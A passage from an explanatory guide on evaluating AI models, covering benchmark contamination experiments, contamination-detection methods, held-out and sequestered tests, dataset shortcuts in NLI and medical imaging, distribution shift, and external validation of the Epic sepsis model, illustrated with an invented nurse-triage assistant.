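To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, the model's accuracy was 66% before this training. Training on reworded duplicates raised it to 86–88% on both halves. Training on texts that resembled the puzzles without duplicating them left it at 65–69%.

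The mixture formula doesn't help here because *m* and *g* are practically equal. An evaluator who compared the leaked items with the clean ones would see no sign of contamination, even though the leak had added about 20 points.

Results on the other two benchmarks were less consistent. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it by more than 8 points. On MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other half, while rewordings added 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively.

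The model in these experiments trained only on duplicates, so the researchers also tested a more realistic proportion. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They wrote four rewordings of each of 125 MuSR items, mixed these 500 into a set of 10,000 training examples, and trained three models on the set ten times over. On the 125 MuSR items without duplicates, the contaminated versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than versions trained on clean data.

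This dose may still be too high. The estimate comes from simple Python exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Over ten passes, each model also trained on rewordings of each item 40 times. For Olmo 3, the two versions were level on the unleaked items after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing because both models had a clear gain after five passes.

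The researchers call these gains "shallow generalisation" because they mostly didn't extend to control benchmarks, which are supposed to test similar skills with different items. The controls were weak, however. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may not improve on a test even if its reasoning has improved somewhat. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The gains on MBPP did spread. Rewordings raised accuracy on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. So there is good evidence that semantic duplicates can raise scores on items that did not leak, but much weaker evidence that the improvement is confined to the benchmark.

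### When leaks fade

Other leaks have no measurable effect on the final score. Bordt and colleagues trained language models from scratch, with up to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They inserted exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data, repeating them 4 to 144 times, and left out 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text per parameter.

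At the recommended training length, a model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on questions left out of its training data and 65% on questions inserted four times. Longer training shrank such gaps. For a model with 124 million parameters, inserting 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the recommended length but had no measurable effect at 15 times. In another run, the researchers inserted the copies early and then continued training on other text. After a further five times the recommended length, even 144 copies no longer had any effect. They also inserted questions four times into the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

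Many current models are trained on much more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Llama 3 70B, for example, was reportedly trained on more than ten times the recommended amount. Bordt and colleagues estimate that many large models have forgotten the data from the start of their training.

Their experiments covered only exact copies, so the effect of semantic duplicates may fade differently. The effect was strongest for questions that recurred throughout training, as popular test questions on the web presumably do. A model also needs much further training to forget leaked questions, and it may not get that training if the leak occurs in post-training, as it did with ZebraLogic.

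*The Contamination Paradox* proposes an explanation for why leaks matter much more in some experiments than in others. How far a model memorises a test depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training error. The study therefore relates benchmark performance to the test's share of the training text. Bordt and colleagues' 10,000 questions, inserted once, made up about 0.003% of the 15.5 billion training tokens for their 774-million-parameter model. Their share of the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 70B would be about a thousand times smaller, which should reduce memorisation. But that model also has about 90 times as many parameters, which should increase it. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger in the largest ones.

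Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH is a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, and the model has to write out a solution to each. Accuracy changed little with up to ten copies but rose sharply at around 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the researchers concluded that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics.

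That seems right for these models, but it doesn't contradict the MuSR result. The uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems, so they were probably too weak to learn anything general from the copies. The Olmo and Qwen models were at least 20 times larger.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on new text weakened the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems reduced the models' test error when the original data held fewer than ten copies of the test, and increased it when the data held more, apparently because the models forgot the memorised solutions. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 in lightly contaminated ones. An evaluator could therefore run a test at several temperatures as a simple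 check for verbatim memorisation, although the same pattern may not hold in much larger models.

### Checks without the training data

Most evaluators cannot search a model's training data, so they look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Membership inference checks whether a text was in the training data, often by measuring how much probability the model assigns to each successive token. The result for a single text is unreliable because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never saw them. Newer methods therefore combine evidence from many items.

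Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on models with up to 27 billion parameters:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model can't have seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison items.
- CoDeC places another item from the same dataset in front of each suspect item. This usually helps a model predict text from an unfamiliar dataset, but can hurt if the model has memorised the dataset.

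Of 335 verdicts on 25 models, only 201 (60%) were correct. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, probably because these portions differ in style or difficulty from the test portions used for comparison. It also missed training on a set of medical exam questions in every medical model tested. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 32 cases when it had only 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark, and in 23 of 32 when it had nearly full collections. CoDeC could distinguish broad types of data, but often gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

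The 60% figure depends on the mix of cases, so it isn't the chance that a verdict on another model would be correct. A method that always returned "not trained" would score well if few of the cases involved training. For example, 12 of the 13 verdicts that Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got right on OLMo 2 were "not trained".

A finding of "no evidence of contamination" is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how large a leak the method could have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that a method has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

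smallest detectable *f* ≈ 2.49 / (*e* · √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of items and *e* is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. Suppose a detector with *e* = 0.5 finds nothing in the 1,000 triage messages. The smallest share of seen messages it could reliably detect is 2.49 / (0.5 × 31.6), or about 16%. A leak of that size could add 4 points to the score if the model were 95% accurate on leaked messages and 70% on clean ones. The 16% figure assumes that the evaluator already knows the detector's average score on unseen messages. If the evaluator has to estimate that average from another 1,000 messages, the figure rises to about 22%.

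Even this formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes in nine settings that had passed their validity checks, and it was poorly calibrated in all nine. Simulating the planned audit gave more cautious sample sizes. Like the mixture formula, the formula also assumes that leaked items don't affect the model's behaviour on clean ones.

An evaluator who can see only the model's answers can cut a test item short and ask the model to complete it. If the model reproduces a long and arbitrary passage exactly, it has almost certainly trained on it. Filling a short gap is much weaker evidence. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 513 MMLU questions with either one word or one wrong answer option hidden. They flagged a question if the model restored the word exactly or produced at least half the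 words of the hidden option. This flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, compared with 13.8% for a web search for overlapping text. The 72.5% is not a credible estimate of contamination, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and the study had no newly written questions to show how often the models would do so.

Paraphrasing an item tests whether the model depends on its exact wording. In the same study, average accuracy on about 100 questions fell by 5.1 points after GPT-4o paraphrased them, but it rose for two of the six models. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the harness.

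In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) delete parts of 100 questions, reword them and add irrelevant material. They treat it as suspicious if a model does better on several damaged versions together than on one faithful copy. An innocent explanation is that several rewrites give the model more chances to interpret the question.

Even a well-run paraphrase check mainly detects verbatim memorisation. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on many rewordings, as in the MuSR experiment, to do worse on another.

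### Tests the model cannot have copied

An evaluator can write a new test that matches the old one instead of looking for leaks. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Human writers at Scale AI, a company that produces AI training and test data, wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, matching the estimated number of steps in the originals. Reviewers checked each problem and other workers solved it independently, which left 1,375. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched too, and called it GSM1k.

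The team had to show that the new GSM1k problems were no harder than the old GSM8K ones. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

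Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned more probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised some of it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the worst affected models could solve new problems; for example, Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

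This was an expensive way to test for one kind of inflation. People could hardly tell GSM1k from GSM8K, so anything a model learned from GSM8K about problems of this type would help on both. In the mixture formula, accuracy on GSM1k estimates *g*, including any gains that spread from leaked items. Zhang and colleagues think the leading models may have shown no drop because they had become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems, even if they had also trained on GSM8K.

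Material dated after training is a cheaper source of unseen items. The triage service gets new messages every day, so the developer could freeze the assistant, collect the next month's messages and pay nurses to label them. Exact copies of those messages can't be in the training data if the stated training date is correct. The assistant must also have no way to look up answers during the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats such retrieval as a separate route for leaks, alongside training data and the surrounding software.

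Some of next month's messages will repeat last year's questions in different words. This would weaken a claim about reasoning on new problems, but not a claim about performance on this inbox. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshing benchmarks or sampling them from a growing pool, but scores from different months are then harder to compare because they come from different items.

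A sequestered test set is held by a trusted keeper, and developers never see its items. NIST's new voluntary testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, works this way (NIST, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the first tasks are for models that process both images and text, and come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can submit original datasets to see how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others. NIST promises that nobody will train on the test data.

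Governments also want held-out tests of dangerous capabilities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI and a NIST centre have produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses, and that Scale has tested about 30 leading models on it. Testing a closed model normally means sending it the questions, so whoever keeps the test must trust the company not to save them for training. Zhang and colleagues kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve in case a company did save them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the NIST centre is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

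Even when a test is kept secret, the training data can contain semantic duplicates of its questions, because other people can write equivalent questions without seeing the test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. If the test's keeper returns a score after every submission, the developer can still submit many variants of the model and select the one that scored highest by luck.

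### What a report can say when the training data are closed

Without access to the training data, an evaluator can't establish that a model has never seen the test. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace disclosure of where training data came from. When they examined company models whose training data was undisclosed, they could only compare model families. Google's Gemma 3 looked less exposed to GSM8K's training problems than Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Meta's Llama 3.2, but the researchers could not confirm this.

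The evaluator can still report what each check found and what it could have missed. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* argues for this over a verdict of "clean" or "contaminated". It also cautions that a gap between a model's results on a benchmark and on new, matched tasks doesn't identify training contamination as the cause, because the new tasks may be harder.

For the invented triage assistant, a report might state:

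> The company that trained the underlying model does not disclose its training data. The assistant correctly marked 92% of the 1,000 original test messages and 90% (95% interval roughly 87% to 92%) of 500 messages that arrived after the company had released the model. Chance could easily explain the difference. A membership test found no sign that the model had trained on the original messages, but the test could have missed a leak of up to about 160 of them. We could not check whether the model had trained on similar messages from other sources. We claim about 90% accuracy on messages to this inbox and make no claim about medical judgement in general.

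The claim is based on the 500 new messages because interpreting that result requires only the model's release date, not the company's account of its training data. To make the broader claim about medical judgement, the developer would need different evidence, including a control benchmark from the same field. Spiesberger and colleagues advise choosing one on which the model scores well above chance, so that a lack of improvement is informative.

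Readers should also be careful when comparing open and closed models. The ZebraLogic error was found because the Olmo team had published its data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to infer that Olmo is unusually contaminated. A closed model may have no known leaks only because nobody outside the company can search its training data.

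## Checking for shortcuts in the dataset

A model can't have copied test messages that arrived after its training, but it can still score well on them without the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose clinic staff forwarded 80 of the 100 urgent messages in the invented triage test and 60 of the other 900. A program that marks every message with "FWD" urgent and ignores all other words would get 80 urgent messages and 840 others right. It would score 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, the same accuracy as the assistant.

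Testing on a random held-out part of the data can't reveal the problem, because forwarded messages make up about the same share of the training and test sets. The letters therefore predict urgency equally well in both.

### Two older cases

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%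 against a baseline of about 35%.

The classifier was picking up the workers' writing habits. They often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise. They replaced "dog" with "animal" to write something that had to be true, and added a purpose, such as catching a stick, to write something merely possible. The example in their instructions followed much the same patterns.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on these cues. That seems right, although 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, and items with typical wording may simply be easier. Deleting the easy items wouldn't solve the problem. If the dataset's builders removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would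 become a cue for the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the cues. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on sentences that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may contain similar cues.

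The other case comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Their positive and negative images came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They drew positive images from 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, would predict the diagnosis.

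The resulting models did well on held-out images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Models trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, had a similar drop when tested on the original two collections.

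### Tests for shortcuts

The table applies the main tests to the invented assistant.

| Test | What to do | Result that counts against the claim | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baselines | Score "always urgent", "never urgent" and "urgent if forwarded" | The assistant barely beats one of them | The metric may hide a real difference |
| Removing input | Delete the patient's words and keep the header | The assistant still does much better than a constant answer | The header may hold real information, and the assistant may not rely on it when it has the full message |
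| Changing the evidence | Change "I can breathe normally" to "I can't breathe normally" | The assistant's answer stays the same | The right answer may not have changed, or the edited message may read oddly |
| Swapping the cue | Add "FWD" to non-urgent messages and delete it from urgent ones | The assistant's answer changes | Any small edit might have the same effect |
| Splitting by source | Score forwarded and direct messages separately | The assistant misses many more urgent messages in one group | That group may contain harder cases |

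### Trivial baselines

A model that gives every case the same answer can still score well on a published metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. Its builders labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe.

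R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the records a model flags that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A program that calls every record unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the base rate π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

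F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid output scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could all tell unsafe records from benign ones to some extent. F1 does not directly count benign records that are correctly cleared, so a program that flags every record as unsafe loses only some precision.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of benign records that the model correctly clears. A model that gives every record the same answer scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy can differ widely between models with similar F1 scores. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the benign records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, which implies that it flagged about 55% of the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cleared 4% of the benign records and flagged practically all the unsafe ones, for a balanced accuracy of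 0.52. Those figures give both models an F1 of about 0.70.

Balanced accuracy exposes a program that always gives the same answer, but a program that uses a shortcut can still score well on it. In the invented triage test, the program that reads only "FWD" has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 93%, so its balanced accuracy is about 87%. An evaluator needs to score that program too, along with any other simple rule that might score well on the data.

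AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated a model's safety score by averaging the share of grading criteria it met on each task and subtracting that average from one. An agent that did nothing should therefore get an almost perfect score. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, and it is one of the weakest models on science questions. Weakness can't fully explain its score, because Mistral Nemo is about as weak and scored 0.35. Evaluators should still check that a model can complete similar harmless tasks before treating a high score as evidence of good behaviour.

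The three benchmarks also ranked the 18 models differently. Wang and colleagues expected this because the benchmarks test different behaviours, but it means a developer can't substitute one "safety score" for another. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory. Neither limitation affects the 0.690, which follows from the base rate alone.

### Removing the question or the image

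If a model can answer without something that a real answer requires, such as the question, the test contains a shortcut. In multiple-choice tests, the shortcut is often the wording of the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's builders used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, and machine-written options seem easier to spot. The small model also scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test revised to remove an earlier shortcut.

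These results show how well a model could do on the datasets without the question, but not whether any particular model uses this shortcut when it has the question. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 existing models the answer options without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then studied 180 samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of this reasoning was plainly superficial. In one example, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because only the engine didn't belong in a kitchen. This was the right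 answer to the hidden question, which asked for an example of a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle and got the question wrong.

More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the missing ARC question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if its answer was wrong. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that the test is bad. But written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

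An evaluator can also do the reverse and withhold the answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that withholding them lowered the accuracy of twelve models on 2,576 medical questions by an average of 31.3 percentage points. Producing an answer is harder than recognising one, for students as well as models, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop. The result still matters for a system like the triage assistant, because patients don't send a list of possible diagnoses with their messages.

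Tests of medical image reading have a similar weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. They then asked the same questions without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy.

This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, a ratio of 67%. But random guessing would score 20%, so without the images the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing (23.9 of 45.5 points).

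Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions were new to the model, but they came from the same dataset as the training questions and so contained the same cues.

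A model may also answer correctly without an image for legitimate reasons. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used questions from two medical journals, with each question pairing an image with a short description of the patient. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. A doctor could presumably also guess many of these diagnoses from the description alone.

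The researchers therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which suggests that the original options had supplied the clue. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. Declining was the best behaviour even though it produced the lowest score, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

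The wording of the prompt matters as well. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. An evaluator who uses only that prompt may underestimate how much of the test a model can answer from the text. Pooling results for different kinds of image can also mislead. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that, across ten domains, the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

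One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, removing any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly. About a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions that the model got wrong from the text alone, so any remaining reliance on the text lowered its score. Asadi and colleagues advise using filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

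### Changing the evidence or the cue

A model may behave differently when the image is removed than when it has one, so a more direct test keeps the question and changes the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same right answer and once with the opposite one. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep its answers after the first swap and reverse them after the second.

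When the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite right answer, four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers. They changed 18–26% when the new X-ray had the same right answer, so they were using the image, but not well. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, about the same whether or not the finding had changed. Without the same-answer swap as a control, its 15.0% might have been mistaken for a weak ability to read X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes every time.

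Because the labels came from radiology reports, label errors could explain some of these failures, but not most of them. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

Gu and colleagues made a similar swap in 40 *NEJM* questions, choosing new images that made a previously wrong option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image and repeated its old answers could score at most 16.7% on the new versions, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

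*Medical-Checklist* (2026) creates such pairs with less work. Each image has a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one medical term replaced at random. Many of the altered captions are clearly wrong, so failing this test is strong evidence against a model, while passing it is only weak evidence in its favour.

To test a suspected shortcut, the evaluator changes the cue and leaves the evidence unchanged. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between DeGrave and colleagues' two collections. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. To check that editing alone hadn't caused these changes, they also swapped 1,000 random patches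 of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

Somebody has to suspect the cue before they can run this test. DeGrave and colleagues found the letters by using software that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. For text, Gururangan and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with each label. The triage developer could do the same in an afternoon, and "FWD" would be near the top of the list.

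### Splitting the data by source

A pooled score can hide that a model does well on one source for a bad reason. Lotfinia and colleagues used MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, as a control and gave it only the questions. It scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two systems that received the X-rays. The questions came from three sources. On one, every finding was present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The control usually answered yes, and it scored 91.8% on that source but 46.4% on another, where the right answers were nearly evenly divided between yes and no. On questions that required the image, the best multimodal system beat the control by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

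In the invented triage test, the three-letter program catches all 80 urgent messages that staff forwarded and none of the 20 that patients sent directly. If the assistant also caught more of the forwarded messages, but by a smaller margin, the direct messages might just be vaguer and so harder to classify. The developer could check by asking a second nurse to label both groups without the headers. If the nurse did equally well on both, difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

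Splitting the data by source can't reveal a shortcut that works in every source. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both groups of hospitals, a model can use it to score well at the new ones.

### Shortcuts that also work in use

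Some shortcuts still work after deployment, and relying on them can be reasonable. A forwarded message has already worried a member of staff, and a nurse sorting the inbox would take that into account. Doctors also consider a patient's age and history when they read an X-ray. If the assistant relies on forwarding, the claim that it recognises urgency is false, but a claim about its accuracy on this inbox can still be true.

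However, once staff learn that forwarding a message moves it to the top of the queue, they will probably forward more of them. The service would have to keep checking how many messages staff forward and how many urgent direct messages the assistant misses. It would also have to decide whether it can accept errors that fall almost entirely on patients who write in themselves.

A model that relies on a shortcut may also give users only information they already have. The nurse can see "FWD" without any help. Similarly, a model that infers illness from how staff took an X-ray may only reflect the suspicion that led them to take it that way. The triage service could compare the assistant with the three-letter program to see what the assistant adds. If the two agree on nearly every message, the service should use the program, because it costs almost nothing and its failures are easy to predict.

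## Testing under the conditions of use

The developer of the invented triage service can predict that the three-letter program will fail as soon as staff stop forwarding messages. The assistant may also fail when conditions change, but its score does not show which changes matter. The developer therefore has to work out how the messages in use will differ from the test messages and test the assistant on those differences.

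### What can change

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. It happens in the invented service when the inbox opens to parents of infants, or when patients start dictating their messages and the transcripts arrive without punctuation.

The share of each outcome can also change, which is called prevalence shift or label shift. During a flu outbreak, for example, urgent messages might rise from 10% to 20% of the inbox, even though a typical urgent message looks much the same as before.

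In concept shift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes. "I have lost my sense of smell" meant something different to a nurse in April 2020 than it had a year earlier. A new policy can have the same effect. If the service starts promising a same-day reply to anyone who runs out of insulin, some messages that nurses marked "not urgent" last year would now be urgent, so the old answer key is wrong for those messages.

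The data the developer needs to collect depends on the type of change. New kinds of input require new labelled messages. For concept shift, nurses may only need to relabel the old messages under the new rule. For a change in prevalence, the developer can often start by recalculating the existing results.

Real changes tend to mix all of these, and benchmarks built to study distribution shift cover few of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the builders of the NICO++ image benchmark measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range of both.

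### When urgent messages are rare

Suppose the assistant just meets the service's thresholds. It flags 90% of urgent messages (its sensitivity, or recall) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). A nurse who sees a flag wants to know the chance that it is right, which is called the positive predictive value. If *π* is the share of messages that are urgent, then:

chance that a flag is right = sensitivity · *π* / (sensitivity · *π* + (1 − specificity) · (1 − *π*))

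The table works this out for 10,000 invented messages.

| Share urgent | Urgent messages flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 | 8% | 90% |

The assistant and its accuracy are the same in every row. But a developer might test on equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages, perhaps because urgent ones are scarce, and then tell nurses that nine flags in ten are right. In an inbox where 1% of messages are urgent, that figure would be about eleven times too high. For even half the flags to be right in that inbox, the assistant would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

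If a report gives sensitivity and specificity separately, readers can redo this calculation for their own inbox. The calculation assumes that neither rate changes with prevalence, which is not always true. For example, in a month with few urgent messages, most of them may come from patients who play down their symptoms, and the assistant may miss a larger share of those.

### A sepsis alarm at other hospitals

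External validation means testing a finished model on data from places, times or sources not used to build it. A well-known case involves the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model came with Epic's record-keeping software, which many American hospitals use.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

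According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of this first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figure was therefore achievable in some places, but a hospital that relied on it could have been badly misled. Differences in method probably explain part of the spread. The review *Transforming sepsis management* notes that the case definition and the prevalence of sepsis in the data both strongly affect such measures.

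Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much better than the first version's, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff received many alerts, few of which were right. A model with a high AUC can still give mostly false alarms because AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. The study advises every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally.

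Shortcuts are one cause of such failures at new sites, as with the chest X-ray models that lost half their predictive performance on Spanish images.

### Rankings that last and levels that don't

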